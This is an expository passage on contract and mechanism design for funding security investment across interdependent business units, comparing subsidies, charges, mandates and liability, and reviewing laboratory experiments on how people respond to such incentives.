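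Outcome payments don't reduce what the manager has to know. Feldman and colleagues assume the manager knows every unit's cost and can find out any team's chance of success. Alpcan's manager needs only a rough idea of marginal contributions at current investments, but has to be able to see the work.

### Paying for both spending and success

In most security projects the manager can see part of the work, and can then combine the two kinds of payment. Suppose that in the three-unit example, each unit's cost of 3 consists of 2 for equipment and staff time, which the manager can verify, and 1 for care, which nobody can see. A unit that spends the 2 without taking care adds nothing to the chance of success.

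If the manager reimburses the verified 2, the promised payment on success only has to cover the remaining 1. For a team of three, that payment is 1/0.1, or 10 per unit. The manager then commits 6 in reimbursements and 30 in promises, or 36 instead of 90, and gets all three units to work. The expected payment falls from 72 to 30. Under pure outcome payments, the manager has to promise ten times any cost that could have been verified and reimbursed directly.

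### When units have more than two choices

The guarantee for teams whose units either work or shirk fails if even one unit has a third option. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025) proved in *One Action Too Many* that, with a budget and diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can then guarantee any fraction of the best result, however small. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

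In the proof, one unit can choose between a good action, which alone gives the project at least an even chance of success, and a cheap one that adds almost nothing. Every other unit either works or doesn't. The budget is barely enough to pay for the good action, and at that price the unit prefers the cheap one unless one particular half of the other units works, which makes the cheap action a little less useful. The manager therefore has to find the right half. With 20 other units there are 184,756 possible halves, and with 50 about 126 trillion. Any wrong guess leaves the project with almost no chance of success.

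The impossibility result needs a budget, a unit with more than two options, and unrestricted diminishing returns, all at once. If each action adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, an efficient algorithm can still get as close as the manager likes to the best result. Under a condition called gross substitutes, an efficient algorithm can still guarantee a constant fraction of the best result. This condition roughly means that when one input gets more expensive, the manager never wants less of the others. The hard case also involves an extremely artificial project. For a manager with a few dozen units, the theorem is therefore a reason not to trust a general-purpose method, but the manager can still expect to find a decent contract for a particular project.

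The theorem matters in practice because the cheap action is the sort of box-ticking that makes hidden effort a problem. A promised subsidy large enough to make a unit act may still leave it preferring the cheap action.

### Paying for a fall in risk

Success or failure is a coarse measure for a system that needs protection every day. *Dynamic Contract Design for Systemic Cyber Risk Management of Interdependent Enterprise Networks* (Chen, Zhu and Başar, 2019) models a network owner who pays a security professional according to the level of risk over time. The paper calls this professional the risk manager, so the risk manager in its model receives the money. The owner can see the risk at each part of the network but not how much effort the professional puts in. Risk grows by itself, spreads between the parts, falls with effort and fluctuates at random.

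The owner suggests a level of effort and works out how the risk should change if the professional follows the suggestion. Pay goes up if the risk falls more than expected and down if it falls less. Chen and colleagues proved that under contracts of this form the professional follows the suggestion exactly when that effort maximizes the reward for lower risk minus the cost of the effort at that moment. The professional doesn't need to consider the future, because extra effort now doesn't improve the expected terms later. This removes the reason to hold back effort that exists under Alpcan's scheme.

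In their example, each unit of risk costs the owner 5,000 dollars a year. Risk starts at 5 units and, in this calculation, would grow to 13.6 in a year if nobody did anything. The best contract at first pays about 17,300 dollars for each unit of risk removed. This rate falls to 5,000 by the end of the year because removing risk earlier prevents more growth. The expected risk at the end of the year is about 0.5 units.

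But nothing in the model keeps risk above zero. If the risk grows twice as fast, at the rate Chen and colleagues use in their network examples, the formulas for a single part of the network give a risk of about −13 by the end of the year, so the owner is paying to remove risk that doesn't exist.

When the costs and rewards are linear in money and in risk, and the cost of effort is quadratic, the owner does as well as if the professional's effort were visible. In this case the professional doesn't mind pay that varies with luck, so the owner can tie pay closely to the outcome without paying extra for the uncertainty. If the professional dislikes this variation, the owner generally does worse when effort is hidden. Pay also varies more when the random shocks to different parts of the network are linked.

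The contract directs more effort to the parts of the network that endanger others most, and a part's own exposure to its neighbours matters little. This matches the efficient subsidy, which depends on how much a unit benefits the others. But the model has only one professional, so nobody can rely on a colleague's work, and the owner has no fixed budget. The owner also has to know how risk spreads through the network, and so still needs an equivalent of the matrix W.

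### What outcome payments encourage

Outcome payments can also make a unit careless about rare disasters. In *Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk*, Li and Williams (2022) studied managers who can secretly take actions that bring gains now but expose the firm to large losses later. They found that standard pay-for-performance contracts, which usually help when effort is hidden, may lead such managers to take too much risk.

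Security units face a similar choice. Suppose a precaution costs a unit 1 a year and removes a 2 percent yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the organisation 100. The precaution is worth 2 a year to the organisation, so the unit should take it. If the manager pays a bonus of 10 for every year without an incident, the precaution raises the unit's chance of the bonus by at most 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2. A unit that bears none of the loss will skip the precaution and still collect the bonus nearly every year. The manager would have to raise the bonus to 50 to make the precaution worthwhile for the unit. If the manager can check that the unit has taken the precaution, a subsidy of just over 0.8 on top of the existing bonus would be enough.

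## How do subsidies compare with charges, taxes and mandates?

The six-unit example assumes the manager's budget of 3 comes from outside the units. But headquarters has little money that its divisions didn't earn, and an international organisation depends largely on its members' contributions. If the units supply the budget, the subsidy moves money between them, and some pay in more than they get back.

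Suppose headquarters raises the 3 by charging each unit 0.5, regardless of how much it invests. A fixed charge, like a fixed grant, doesn't affect how much a unit invests, so F is the same as before. Each unit's own spending on the project also stays the same, so its gain from the subsidy is its extra private benefit.

| Unit | Gain from the subsidy | Gain after a charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | +0.53 |
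| 2 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Total | 1.90 | −1.10 |

Only unit 1 comes out ahead. Together the six units lose 1.10, because their total private benefit less cost was already at its maximum without a subsidy. No other way of dividing the charges could therefore leave all six better off. That loss is the organisation's net cost of raising F from 0.52 to 1.17, and the project is worth subsidising only if the improvement is worth more.

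*Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987) argued that charging divisions for central costs can improve a firm's results when division managers know their own profits and dislike effort.

When units protect one another, a manager can fund subsidies by charging the units and still leave them all better off. In the two-unit example, the efficient subsidies total 0.67, and charging each unit 0.33 to fund them leaves each 0.07 better off than with no scheme. This might not work in larger groups, where a unit can stay out while the others carry on.

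### Two ways of charging some units to pay others

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) looked for schemes that meet three conditions. First, the units make the investments that minimise their total cost, which is expected losses plus security spending. Second, the scheme has budget balance, which here means it can run a surplus but not a deficit. Third, participation is voluntary, so each unit must do at least as well by joining as by staying out while all the others join.

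Their main example is a star network, in which one hub connects to several branches. The hub's investment protects everybody, while a branch's investment protects only that branch and the hub. With five branches, each of the six business units expects a loss of 100e^(−x), where x is the total investment that protects it, and each unit of investment costs 10.

Without a scheme, the hub invests 2.30, at a cost of 23.0, because investing more would cost it more than it would save. Each of the six units then expects a loss of 10. The branches invest nothing, since the hub's investment already protects them and adding to it would also cost them more than they would save. The total cost, including expected losses, is 83.0.

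At the optimum, the hub takes all six losses into account and invests 4.09, at a cost of 40.9. Each expected loss falls to 1.67, and the total cost falls to 50.9. The hub's own loss falls by only 8.3, while its spending rises by 17.9, so it needs at least 9.6 in compensation.

The Pivotal mechanism charges each unit for its effect on the others, which is their total cost when it takes part minus their total cost when it stays out. If the difference is negative, the unit receives money. The hub's participation saves the branches 41.7, so the hub receives 41.7. A branch's participation leads the hub to invest slightly more, which raises the others' total cost by 0.16, so each branch pays 0.16. Every unit wants to join, but the manager has to cover a shortfall of 40.9 from other funds.

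The Externality mechanism charges each unit for all the investment that protects it, at a price equal to the unit's own marginal benefit, and refunds what the unit itself spends. Each branch's marginal benefit from the hub's investment of 4.09 is 1.67, so it pays 1.67 × 4.09, or 6.8. The five branches pay 34.1 in total, which goes to the hub. The efficient subsidy would pay the hub the same amount, but here the money comes from the units that benefit.

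This budget always balances, but the branches don't want to join. If one leaves, the other five units still find it worthwhile to have the hub invest 3.91. The branch that left then expects a loss of 2.0 and pays no charge. If it had stayed, it would expect a loss of 1.67 and pay a charge of 6.8, or 8.5 in total.

The two mechanisms also require different information. The Pivotal mechanism belongs to a family in which units report their costs and have no reason to lie. In the security version, though, the hub's payment depends on how little it would invest if it left. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that all units know one another's costs. Otherwise, the hub would have a reason to understate how well it would protect itself after leaving.

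Under the Externality mechanism, each unit proposes an investment and a price for every unit, and the manager adopts the average of the proposed investments. A unit's charge depends on prices that two other units name, so it can't lower its own price. It also pays a penalty if its proposed investments differ from another unit's. At equilibrium the proposals agree, so no unit pays a penalty. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013), which presents an earlier version of the mechanism, doesn't specify how units would reach that equilibrium. With six units, each would have to name twelve numbers, and units that looked ahead could try to manipulate successive rounds, as they can under Alpcan's rule.

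### Why no scheme meets all three conditions every time

The star network is also a case where no other set of charges would work. A branch loses 2.0 if it stays out and 1.67 if it joins, so it will pay at most 0.33 to join. Five branches will therefore pay at most 1.7 in total, which is 7.9 less than the 9.6 the hub needs.

With N units in the star and the same loss function, the most that any scheme can collect after compensating the hub is 10(1 − ln N). That is positive for two units and negative for three or more, and the gap widens as the network grows. (The calculation assumes that if the hub left, it would go on investing 2.30. The branches might instead protect themselves and leave the hub free to invest nothing, in which case it would demand 42.6 to join.)

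The manager can't withhold the hub's protection from a branch that leaves. Economists call such goods non-excludable. If the manager were dividing up network capacity instead, a unit that refused to pay would get none, and the threat of exclusion would make it willing to pay.

The branches can afford to fund the hub. Compared with no scheme, the optimum saves each of them 8.3, or 41.7 in total, which is more than four times what the hub needs. Each would willingly pay its share if its refusal would end the scheme, but when one branch refuses, the other units keep most of the scheme going.

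Naghizadeh and Liu give a second counterexample, in which security depends on the least protected unit. They replace the strict minimum with a smooth approximation that gets closer to it as a parameter ρ rises. The three conditions conflict when there are more than 2(e/2)^ρ units, which means at least 3 units at ρ = 1, 10 at ρ = 5 and 44 at ρ = 10. With fewer units, the Externality mechanism satisfies all three. The conflict is therefore weaker when a project's security depends more closely on its least protected unit, because a unit that neglects its defences then also harms itself.

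The result rules out a guarantee for all networks, but the mechanisms can still succeed in particular ones. When each unit gains more protection from a neighbour's investment than from an equal investment of its own, a unit's departure can lead to more than one outcome. If the others keep protecting the unit that left, both mechanisms fail. If they stop investing and rely on that unit's investment instead, it has to pay for its own security, and both mechanisms succeed. Naghizadeh and Liu infer that units that deal with each other repeatedly could satisfy all the conditions by responding to a departure with an outcome that is bad for the unit that left.

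### Schemes that claim to satisfy every condition

Two later papers do satisfy all the conditions, but they change the comparison that a unit makes when it decides whether to join.

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who only moves money between units, so payments always sum to zero. Each unit must do at least as well as at a baseline equilibrium, such as the one with no scheme, a condition economists usually call individual rationality. Each unit receives its baseline payoff plus a share of the group's total gain.

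In the star network, the group gains 32.1. If the units shared this equally, each would be 5.3 better off than with no scheme. Each branch would pay 3.0, and the hub would receive 14.9. But a branch would bear a total cost of 4.7, compared with 2.0 if it left and the others stayed. The scheme satisfies Yan and colleagues' condition but fails Naghizadeh and Liu's, so the two results don't contradict each other. The 2026 scheme suits groups that decide together whether to have a scheme, but it doesn't stop one member from leaving afterwards.

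Yan and colleagues also show that a self-financing scheme can only reach outcomes where the units' total payoff is at least as high as at the baseline. A regulator who gives one unit's payoff much more weight than the others' can use up the whole gain, leaving nobody better off. In Alpcan's six-unit example, there is no gain to use up, so a self-financing scheme that leaves no unit worse off can't raise F. Headquarters has to use its own money for a project that matters only to it. Yan and colleagues' scheme also requires the regulator to know how every unit's payoff responds to investment, which Alpcan's manager doesn't know.

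*A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents* (Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2017) does address private information. In its model, each unit is either safe or unsafe in each period, and only the unit itself knows which. Attacks come from outside or spread from unsafe neighbours. Each period, the manager asks every unit for its state and treats one of them, which may restore or protect that unit's security.

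A unit might lie to get treated, so the manager checks its report against its neighbours' later reports. An unsafe unit tends to infect its neighbours. If all the neighbours it can infect report in the next period that they are unsafe, the manager takes this as a sign that the unit was unsafe too. The unit's payment depends on this sign, not on its own report.

For example, suppose all the neighbours report being unsafe 60 percent of the time if the unit was unsafe and 20 percent of the time if it was safe. Suppose also that the other units' combined benefit is 1 when the unit is unsafe and 3 when it is safe. If the manager pays the unit 4 whenever at least one neighbour reports being safe and charges it 1 otherwise, it receives on average

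- 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 if it was unsafe
- 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 if it was safe

Ignoring discounting, the unit thus receives on average exactly what the others gain, so it wants what is best for the whole group and reports truthfully. The payments become extreme when infections rarely spread. If the two chances were 42 and 40 percent, the manager would have to pay 43 or charge 57 to keep the same averages.

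These payments create a large deficit, so each unit pays a fee at the start. The fees cover the manager's expected subsidies, which balances the budget on average but not in every case. Farhadi and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient units will all pay the fee and join, and conclude that the impossibility result doesn't hold when the interaction continues over time.

Their manager can withhold treatment, a power that Naghizadeh and Liu's manager lacks, and this probably explains much of the result. In the model, an unsafe unit stays unsafe until the manager treats it, and it can't buy treatment for itself. A unit that stayed out would lose its security for good after the first successful attack, and to a patient unit that loss outweighs a few safe years. The model therefore fits a central response team that repairs the units' systems, but it doesn't cover units that choose their own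 investments.

### Does the problem arise inside a firm?

If a division can't opt out, the manager doesn't need voluntary participation, and the Externality mechanism's payments achieve the other two conditions. Forcing the branches to join would even benefit them, since each would end up with a cost of 8.5 instead of 10 without the scheme. The only difficulty is that each prefers the others to pay.

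A headquarters that can impose charges on its divisions seems to have more power than Alpcan's risk manager, who can't give orders. These assumptions are consistent if headquarters controls the divisions' money but knows too little about their work to direct it. Even then, a division that can't formally leave can still cause delays and withhold staff. The impossibility result matters more for Alpcan's other cases, because a country can leave an international organisation and a partner in a joint venture can refuse to renew. Naghizadeh and Liu's 2013 paper suggests that a government could make joining a condition of doing business with it, or that members could get a separate benefit, such as a product discount.

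Headquarters still has to find out what security is worth to each division. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers an organisation with partly independent subunits whose managers know things that the head doesn't. The head could pay only the managers who make the correct decision, but would then have to know both what they did and what they should have done, which Groves called "quite unreasonable" in a complex organisation. Profit sharing needs much less information, but one manager's mistake reduces everyone's pay.

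Groves instead added to each subunit's payoff an amount based on what the others report. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) applied the idea to a company whose headquarters makes decisions that affect several divisions. Headquarters acts as if all the divisions' messages were true. The company judges each manager on the division's actual profits and, if the manager's message changed the decision, deducts the reported cost of that change to the other divisions.

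Suppose headquarters is deciding whether to expand a shared monitoring centre. Expansion would add 5 to division A's profits and take 2 from B's and 1 from C's. The total is +2, so headquarters expands. It wouldn't have expanded without A's message, so A's score is its gain of 5 minus the 3 that B and C lose.

B could stop the expansion, and avoid its real loss of 2, by claiming a loss of 10. But because its report would have changed the decision, the company would deduct the 4 that A and C together would have gained. Similarly, if A's true gain had been only 2, exaggerating it to get the expansion would have led to a deduction of 3. Each manager does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

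The arithmetic is the same as in the Pivotal mechanism, but a firm can avoid the budget problem. Groves noted that the compensation can be a "success indicator" instead of money, so the totals don't have to balance. A company could record the score in its managers' performance reviews without moving any cash, but the deficit returns to the extent that bonuses depend on the score.

Another weakness of the scheme is that Groves and Loeb leave out shirking. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* adds managers who dislike effort. It shows that, without uncertainty, a modified version still gives each manager one best strategy whatever the others do, provided that headquarters wants to maximize total profit before deducting the managers' pay. Headquarters then in effect counts their effort as a cost to the firm.

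Managers can also agree to exaggerate. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) gives an example of a Groves scheme in which two managers each earn a tenth of the sum of their own division's actual profit and the other's reported profit. If both report honestly, each earns 8.4. If both overstate their productivity by the same amount, each earns 10.2, although the firm earns no more. Either could earn even more by reporting honestly while the other exaggerated, so in theory the agreement should collapse. In the paper's experiment, however, the share of honest reports fell from 44 to 22 percent once pairs could chat anonymously, and headquarters earned more from simple profit sharing than from the Groves scheme. According to the paper, companies don't use the Groves scheme in practice.

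### Orders, fines and liability

A manager with enough authority could drop the payments and require the investment. In the star network, several instruments would lead the hub to invest the same 4.09. They differ only in who bears the total cost of 50.9.

| Instrument | Hub's cost | Each branch's cost | Manager's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient subsidy from a central budget | 8.5 | 1.7 | 34.1 |
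| Externality mechanism | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Required investment, or a fine for falling short | 42.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Liability for the branches' losses | 50.9 | 0 | 0 |
| (No scheme, with a total cost of 83.0) | 33.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

A mandate leaves the hub 9.6 worse off than with no scheme, so the expected penalty for ignoring the order must exceed 9.6 to make the hub comply. If inspectors check one year in ten, the fine must be more than 96. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) make the general point that regulation, audits and inspections work only if the authority can monitor units accurately and threaten punishment credibly.

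To work out that it should order an investment of 4.09, the centre must also know the hub's costs, the effect of investment on losses and the number of units that depend on the hub. A fine proportional to the shortfall is less sensitive to errors in the target. If the hub pays 8.3 for each unit of investment below the target, it has the same reason to invest as under the efficient subsidy. With a target of 5, it would still invest 4.09 and pay a fine of 7.6, whereas an order to invest 5 would waste money on excessive security. The centre still has to know the right rate for the fine, as it does for a subsidy.

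Liability makes a unit compensate others for harm that its neglect causes. If the hub had to cover the branches' losses, it would count them as its own and invest 4.09 without the centre calculating anything in advance. But the centre would have to trace each loss to its cause afterwards, which Naghizadeh and Liu consider difficult and expensive. A fully compensated branch would also have no reason to protect itself. That does no harm in this example, but it would in a network where the branches should also invest.

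Under a due-care rule, a unit pays after an incident only if it invested less than a stated minimum, which reduces the number of disputes. The centre needs to check investments only after an incident has happened, but it has to know the right minimum. Insurance can also help, but an insured unit may spend less on protecting itself, and the insurer has to inspect its customers to prevent this.

Orders could also raise F to the success threshold of 2.5, which Alpcan's budget can't. Reaching that threshold with subsidies takes about 8.2 under the proportional rule. If headquarters ordered the same investments, it would pay nothing, and the six units would together lose about 5.1, nearly all of it borne by unit 1. The subsidies would cover that loss and leave the units with a combined net gain of 3.1. Subsidies are therefore expensive partly because they pay for the units' consent, and a manager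 with authority over the units can decide how much that consent is worth.

### When a minimum protects everyone from attack

In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams make a case for compulsory minimum spending that holds even if one unit's defences don't directly protect another's. Attackers in their model can see how vulnerable the targets are on average but can't tell which are weak. They keep launching attacks until the expected reward only just covers the cost. When one target spends more, attacks on all targets become less profitable, which benefits the others. No target counts that benefit when it decides what to spend.

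The paper's numerical example shows that a little extra spending may be enough to deter attacks. A successful attack costs the target 10, and an attack is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 percent chance of winning the attacker's reward. By the paper's formulas, each target left to itself spends about 4.4 and still faces a 23 percent chance of a loss, for a total cost of 6.6. If every target spent about 4.6, no attack would be worth launching, so each target would spend 0.2 more but lower its total cost by 2, to 4.6.

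The minimum would have to stay compulsory after the attacks stopped. Otherwise each target could save its entire 4.6 by dropping its defences, and if enough did so, the attackers would return. The result also depends on attackers choosing targets at random instead of moving on to weaker ones.

To set the minimum, the policy-maker needs estimates of what attacks cost, what they earn and how well defences work, but doesn't need to know which units protect one another. Pym and colleagues quote a British parliamentary briefing warning that regulation would always lag behind technology and be hard to monitor. In their own calculation, a minimum of 4.4 instead of 4.6 would achieve almost nothing, so even a small lag could make the minimum ineffective.

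## What have laboratory experiments found?

Subsidies, charges and fines depend on business units responding to money roughly as the models predict. Economists have tested parts of that prediction in the laboratory, usually with students who make the same choice over many rounds and keep some of what they earn. Several of these experiments test an assumption behind Alpcan's mechanism, but none tests the mechanism itself, with its fixed budget and changing rates.

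### Paying people to contribute more than the others

*A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues, 2000) tested a scheme that pays players for contributing more to a shared good than the average of the others and charges them for contributing less. The charges cover the payments, so the scheme costs the organiser nothing. It works like a subsidy with a baseline, but each player's baseline depends on the other players' contributions, so players can't lower their own baseline by contributing less.

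In *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) describe a treatment in which each member of a group of four divided 50 points between a private account with diminishing returns and a shared account that paid every member one point for each point in it. Without a reward for contributing, a self-interested player would put 10 points into the shared account. With a reward of two thirds of a point for each point above the others' average, the same player would put in 30, and each player's earnings would rise from 160 points to 200, out of a possible 205. Falkinger and colleagues found immediate and large gains in many settings, and the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well.

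Bracht and colleagues repeated the test with 84 people in pairs. Every pair played 20 rounds without a scheme and then 20 rounds with one. In some pairs, a player earned 1/3 of a point for each point they contributed above their partner's contribution, and in others the rate was 9/19, or about 0.47. In a third group, partners set subsidy rates for each other before contributing. Without a scheme, self-interested partners would contribute 20 points between them, while 40 would be best for the pair.

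| Scheme | Pairs | Last five rounds before the scheme | Predicted total with the scheme | First five rounds with it | Last five rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1/3 | 12 | 25.1 | 30 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Reward of 9/19 | 15 | 23.0 | 38 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Partners subsidise each other | 15 | 24.4 | 40 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

With both fixed rewards, contributions ended within about one point of the prediction, and they were larger with the higher reward. This is good evidence that people respond to a marginal rate, at least after some practice. But a risk manager pays for the increase in contributions, which the models predicted less well. The lower reward was predicted to add 10 points but added only 3.9, because people were already contributing more than self-interest would suggest. The higher reward added 15.9 of a predicted 18 points.

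A player who put 13 points into the shared account instead of the optimal 10 lost less than half a point out of about 140, so players had little reason to find the exact optimum. The jump when the scheme began is also hard to interpret. The pairs had started the first game at about 36 points and drifted downwards, so some of the jump may have come from starting a new game. No pair played a second game without a scheme, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

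Partners who subsidised each other fell well short of the prediction, and Bracht and colleagues say that people found this scheme harder to understand. An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian (1999) had better results with a simpler choice, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated. Letting players subsidise each other raised cooperation from one third to two thirds. For a choice as complicated as how much to invest, a rate announced by headquarters seems safer than subsidies that the divisions arrange among themselves.

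### Do subsidies for a few players bring in the rest?

Players have more difficulty with games in which investing is worthwhile only if enough others invest. In Hess, Holt and Smith's *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (2007), players who chose at the same time often failed to coordinate on investing. Players did better when they could move one after another, in an order that emerged from their own choices, and when each player's own investment could prevent the largest threat to that player. A manager can have units commit in sequence at no cost, and a unit that visibly commits first gives the others a reason to follow.

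*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) reports the most direct test of tipping, a six-player experiment. The paper is a draft of *The Role of Subsidies in Coordination Games with Interconnected Risk* (2014). In each round, a player could lose 100 talers, a laboratory currency worth two US cents each, and could pay 32 talers for protection.

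| Other players who buy protection | Chance of loss with protection | Chance of loss without it | Expected saving from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | 13.1 |
| 1 | 59% | 75% | 16.4 |
| 2 | 49% | 69% | 20.5 |
| 3 | 36% | 61% | 25.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 32.0 |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 40.0 |

Buying protection breaks even for a player when four of the other five players also buy it, and is profitable only when all five do. In the subsidised groups, two of the six players got a subsidy of 22 talers, which made protection worth buying for them whatever the others did. The other four still had no reason to buy it if only those two did, because it would save them 20.5 talers and cost 32. The subsidy could therefore lead the whole group to buy protection only by making players more optimistic that others would buy it. Tailored subsidies totalling just over 52 talers a round, instead of 44,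 would have made everyone buying protection the only equilibrium among players who care only about their average winnings.

In the experiment, 288 participants in 48 groups played 20 rounds for a one-in-five chance of collecting their winnings. Losses were random in some groups, while players in the rest lost the expected amount every round.

| | Rounds in which players bought protection, no subsidy | Two players subsidised |
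|---|---|---|
| Random losses | 71% | 79% |
| Certain losses | 64% | 74% |

Total earnings, less the cost of the subsidies, were 7 percent higher in the subsidised groups. But the averages include the subsidised players, who bought protection 91 percent of the time and accounted for most of the improvement. If that figure holds for all the subsidised groups, the other four players bought protection about 69 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in groups without a subsidy. Gong and colleagues found that the unsubsidised players expected about 0.3 more of the others to invest and were somewhat more likely to invest themselves.

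Some groups may have tipped, though the average doesn't show it. When losses were random, 6 of 12 subsidised groups had at least five players buying protection at the end, compared with 2 of 10 groups without a subsidy. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. When losses were certain, the subsidy cut the number of groups that collapsed from four to one, but fewer groups reached full protection, 5 of 13 instead of 7.

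The groups then played another 20 rounds without the subsidy. With random losses, the share buying protection stayed at 79 percent. With certain losses, it fell from 74 to 68 percent. In a survey afterwards, 43 percent of the players who faced certain losses thought the lower price was the only reason to buy protection, compared with 22 percent of those who faced random losses. Most players who faced random losses regarded protection as the safer choice. Breaches are random, so these results support the idea that a security subsidy can be temporary. They may not extend to contributions that people make out of goodwill. Gong and colleagues cite a field study by Meier (2007) in which a subsidy for charitable giving raised donations at first but reduced them in the long run.

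### Half price for everyone or free protection for two

*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) compared an equal subsidy with a targeted one. The 95 students played in groups. In each round, every player received 30 cents, could lose 24 cents, and could buy protection for 4 cents. In the basic game of seven players, buying protection was worthwhile only if at least five of the other six also bought it. One version halved the price for everybody. Another gave two of the seven players free protection. Five people played this version, and Shafran set the odds as if two protected players were also in the group.

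Players bought protection in about 37 percent of cases without a subsidy and 63 percent at half price. When two players had free protection, the other five bought it 43 percent of the time, a rise too small to distinguish reliably from ordinary differences between groups. As in the six-player experiment, neither subsidy was large enough to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody buys. At half price, buying was still worthwhile for a player only if three others also bought. With two players protected for free, buying was worthwhile for each of the remaining five only if three of the other four also bought.

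Shafran judged the two subsidies about equally cost-effective, at roughly 50 protected players per dollar. Both look less cost-effective when only the added purchases are counted. Over the first 15 rounds, the half-price offer cost $6.58 and added about 135 purchases to the 194 that players would have made anyway, or 4.9 cents per added purchase. Free protection cost $6.00 and added about 118, or 5.1 cents each. In both cases, the manager paid more per added purchase than the full price of 4 cents. About 59 percent of the half-price money went to protection that players would have bought without it, compared with 44 percent in Alpcan's six-unit example.

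Unlike Alpcan's units, the players did not choose their best response in every round. They were no more likely to buy protection after a round in which it would have been their best choice. They responded more to luck, since unprotected players who had just suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round. Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3 percent of the first 15 rounds. That rose to 10 percent in a game with the same expected payoffs but no charge for protection, so part of the difficulty came from weighing a sure cost against a risk.

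If business units behave like this, a manager who adjusts the subsidy rates after each round will sometimes be reacting to changes in investment caused by a recent breach, not by the subsidy. Waiting several rounds between adjustments would average out some of this noise but make the start slower.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game. Groups did significantly better in the tipping game, but many kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma, which had larger maximum payoffs. Business units that vote on the design of a shared project could make the same mistake.

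### Biased judgements of risk

Some experiments look at where people put their defences instead of how much they spend. *TASHAROK* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2022) combines findings of this kind with the Externality and Pivotal tax mechanisms, which charge some units and pay others. Its evidence that defenders misjudge risk comes from experiments with human subjects, none of whom were asked to pay a tax. Its results on taxes come from proofs and from calculations on four model networks, including an industrial control system and an online shop.

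*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 145 students each distributed 24 units of defence over the links of a small network, through which an attacker tried to reach a target. Each student played ten rounds on each of two networks. Students received $5, plus $7.50 for each network if their defence held in a randomly drawn round.

In the first network, one link was critical, and only 27 percent of students allocated their defences as an unbiased player would. The second network had a link that players should have left undefended, however badly they misjudged the probabilities. Only 29 percent did so, which means many students were spreading their units for the sake of spreading them. Practice helped little, as the average investment in the critical link rose by only about one unit over the ten rounds.

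Abdallah and Naghizadeh's poster on *TASHAROK* gives lower figures for rational subjects, 24 percent in the first test and 18.5 percent in the second. In both accounts, most people are biased. In the poster, 34 percent of subjects improved over the rounds, 45 percent did not learn and 20 percent got worse. The exact learning percentages can't be shares of 145 people, so they probably come from a different or smaller sample.

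To represent the misjudgement, the model uses a formula that turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

When α = 1, a defender perceives probabilities accurately. When α = 0.5, a 1 percent chance feels like 12 percent and a 90 percent chance feels like 72 percent. To such a defender, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 100 to 90 percent seems a great improvement, so putting a little defence on every link looks better than it is.

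This bias can greatly increase the calculated losses. In one worked example, two biased defenders have 28 units of defence between them. A planner who spent the same 28 units without bias would cut the total expected loss by a factor of 205, and a planner as biased as the defenders would cut it by a factor of 30. A risk manager who pays for x_i may therefore raise a unit's spending while much of the money goes to the wrong defences.

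Abdallah and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a more biased defender pays more tax under the Externality mechanism because it perceives a larger benefit from the others' investments. They conclude that such taxes help most where defenders are biased. That conclusion assumes that people who misjudge attacks respond to the tax exactly as the theory predicts, and their experiment gives no evidence about whether they do.

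Other laboratories have tested related mechanisms with mixed results. Van Essen and colleagues (2012) report that in many experiments on the family of mechanisms that includes the Pivotal mechanism, players have settled at the equilibrium. But Bracht and colleagues call the performance of three earlier mechanisms, including one from that family, disappointing. Players can reach an equilibrium and still do badly if the equilibrium is inefficient.

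### How far students resemble business units

Using students as subjects may not be a serious problem, because they often behave like professionals in experiments. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies comparing the two groups. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals came closer to the theory's predictions. Other research they cite found cybersecurity professionals as prone to misjudging probabilities as the general population.

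Unlike an individual, a business unit usually has several people who set its budget together. Gong and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, individuals cooperated less than groups when outcomes were certain but more when outcomes were random. Security outcomes are random, so experiments on individuals may overstate how readily business units would cooperate.

Shafran's students risked 24 cents a round and earned about $9 in half an hour, while a division head may risk a career and spends the company's money. These differences could make a division more or less careful than a student. The students could also read their payoffs or chances of loss from a table, while a division has to guess what another security engineer would be worth.

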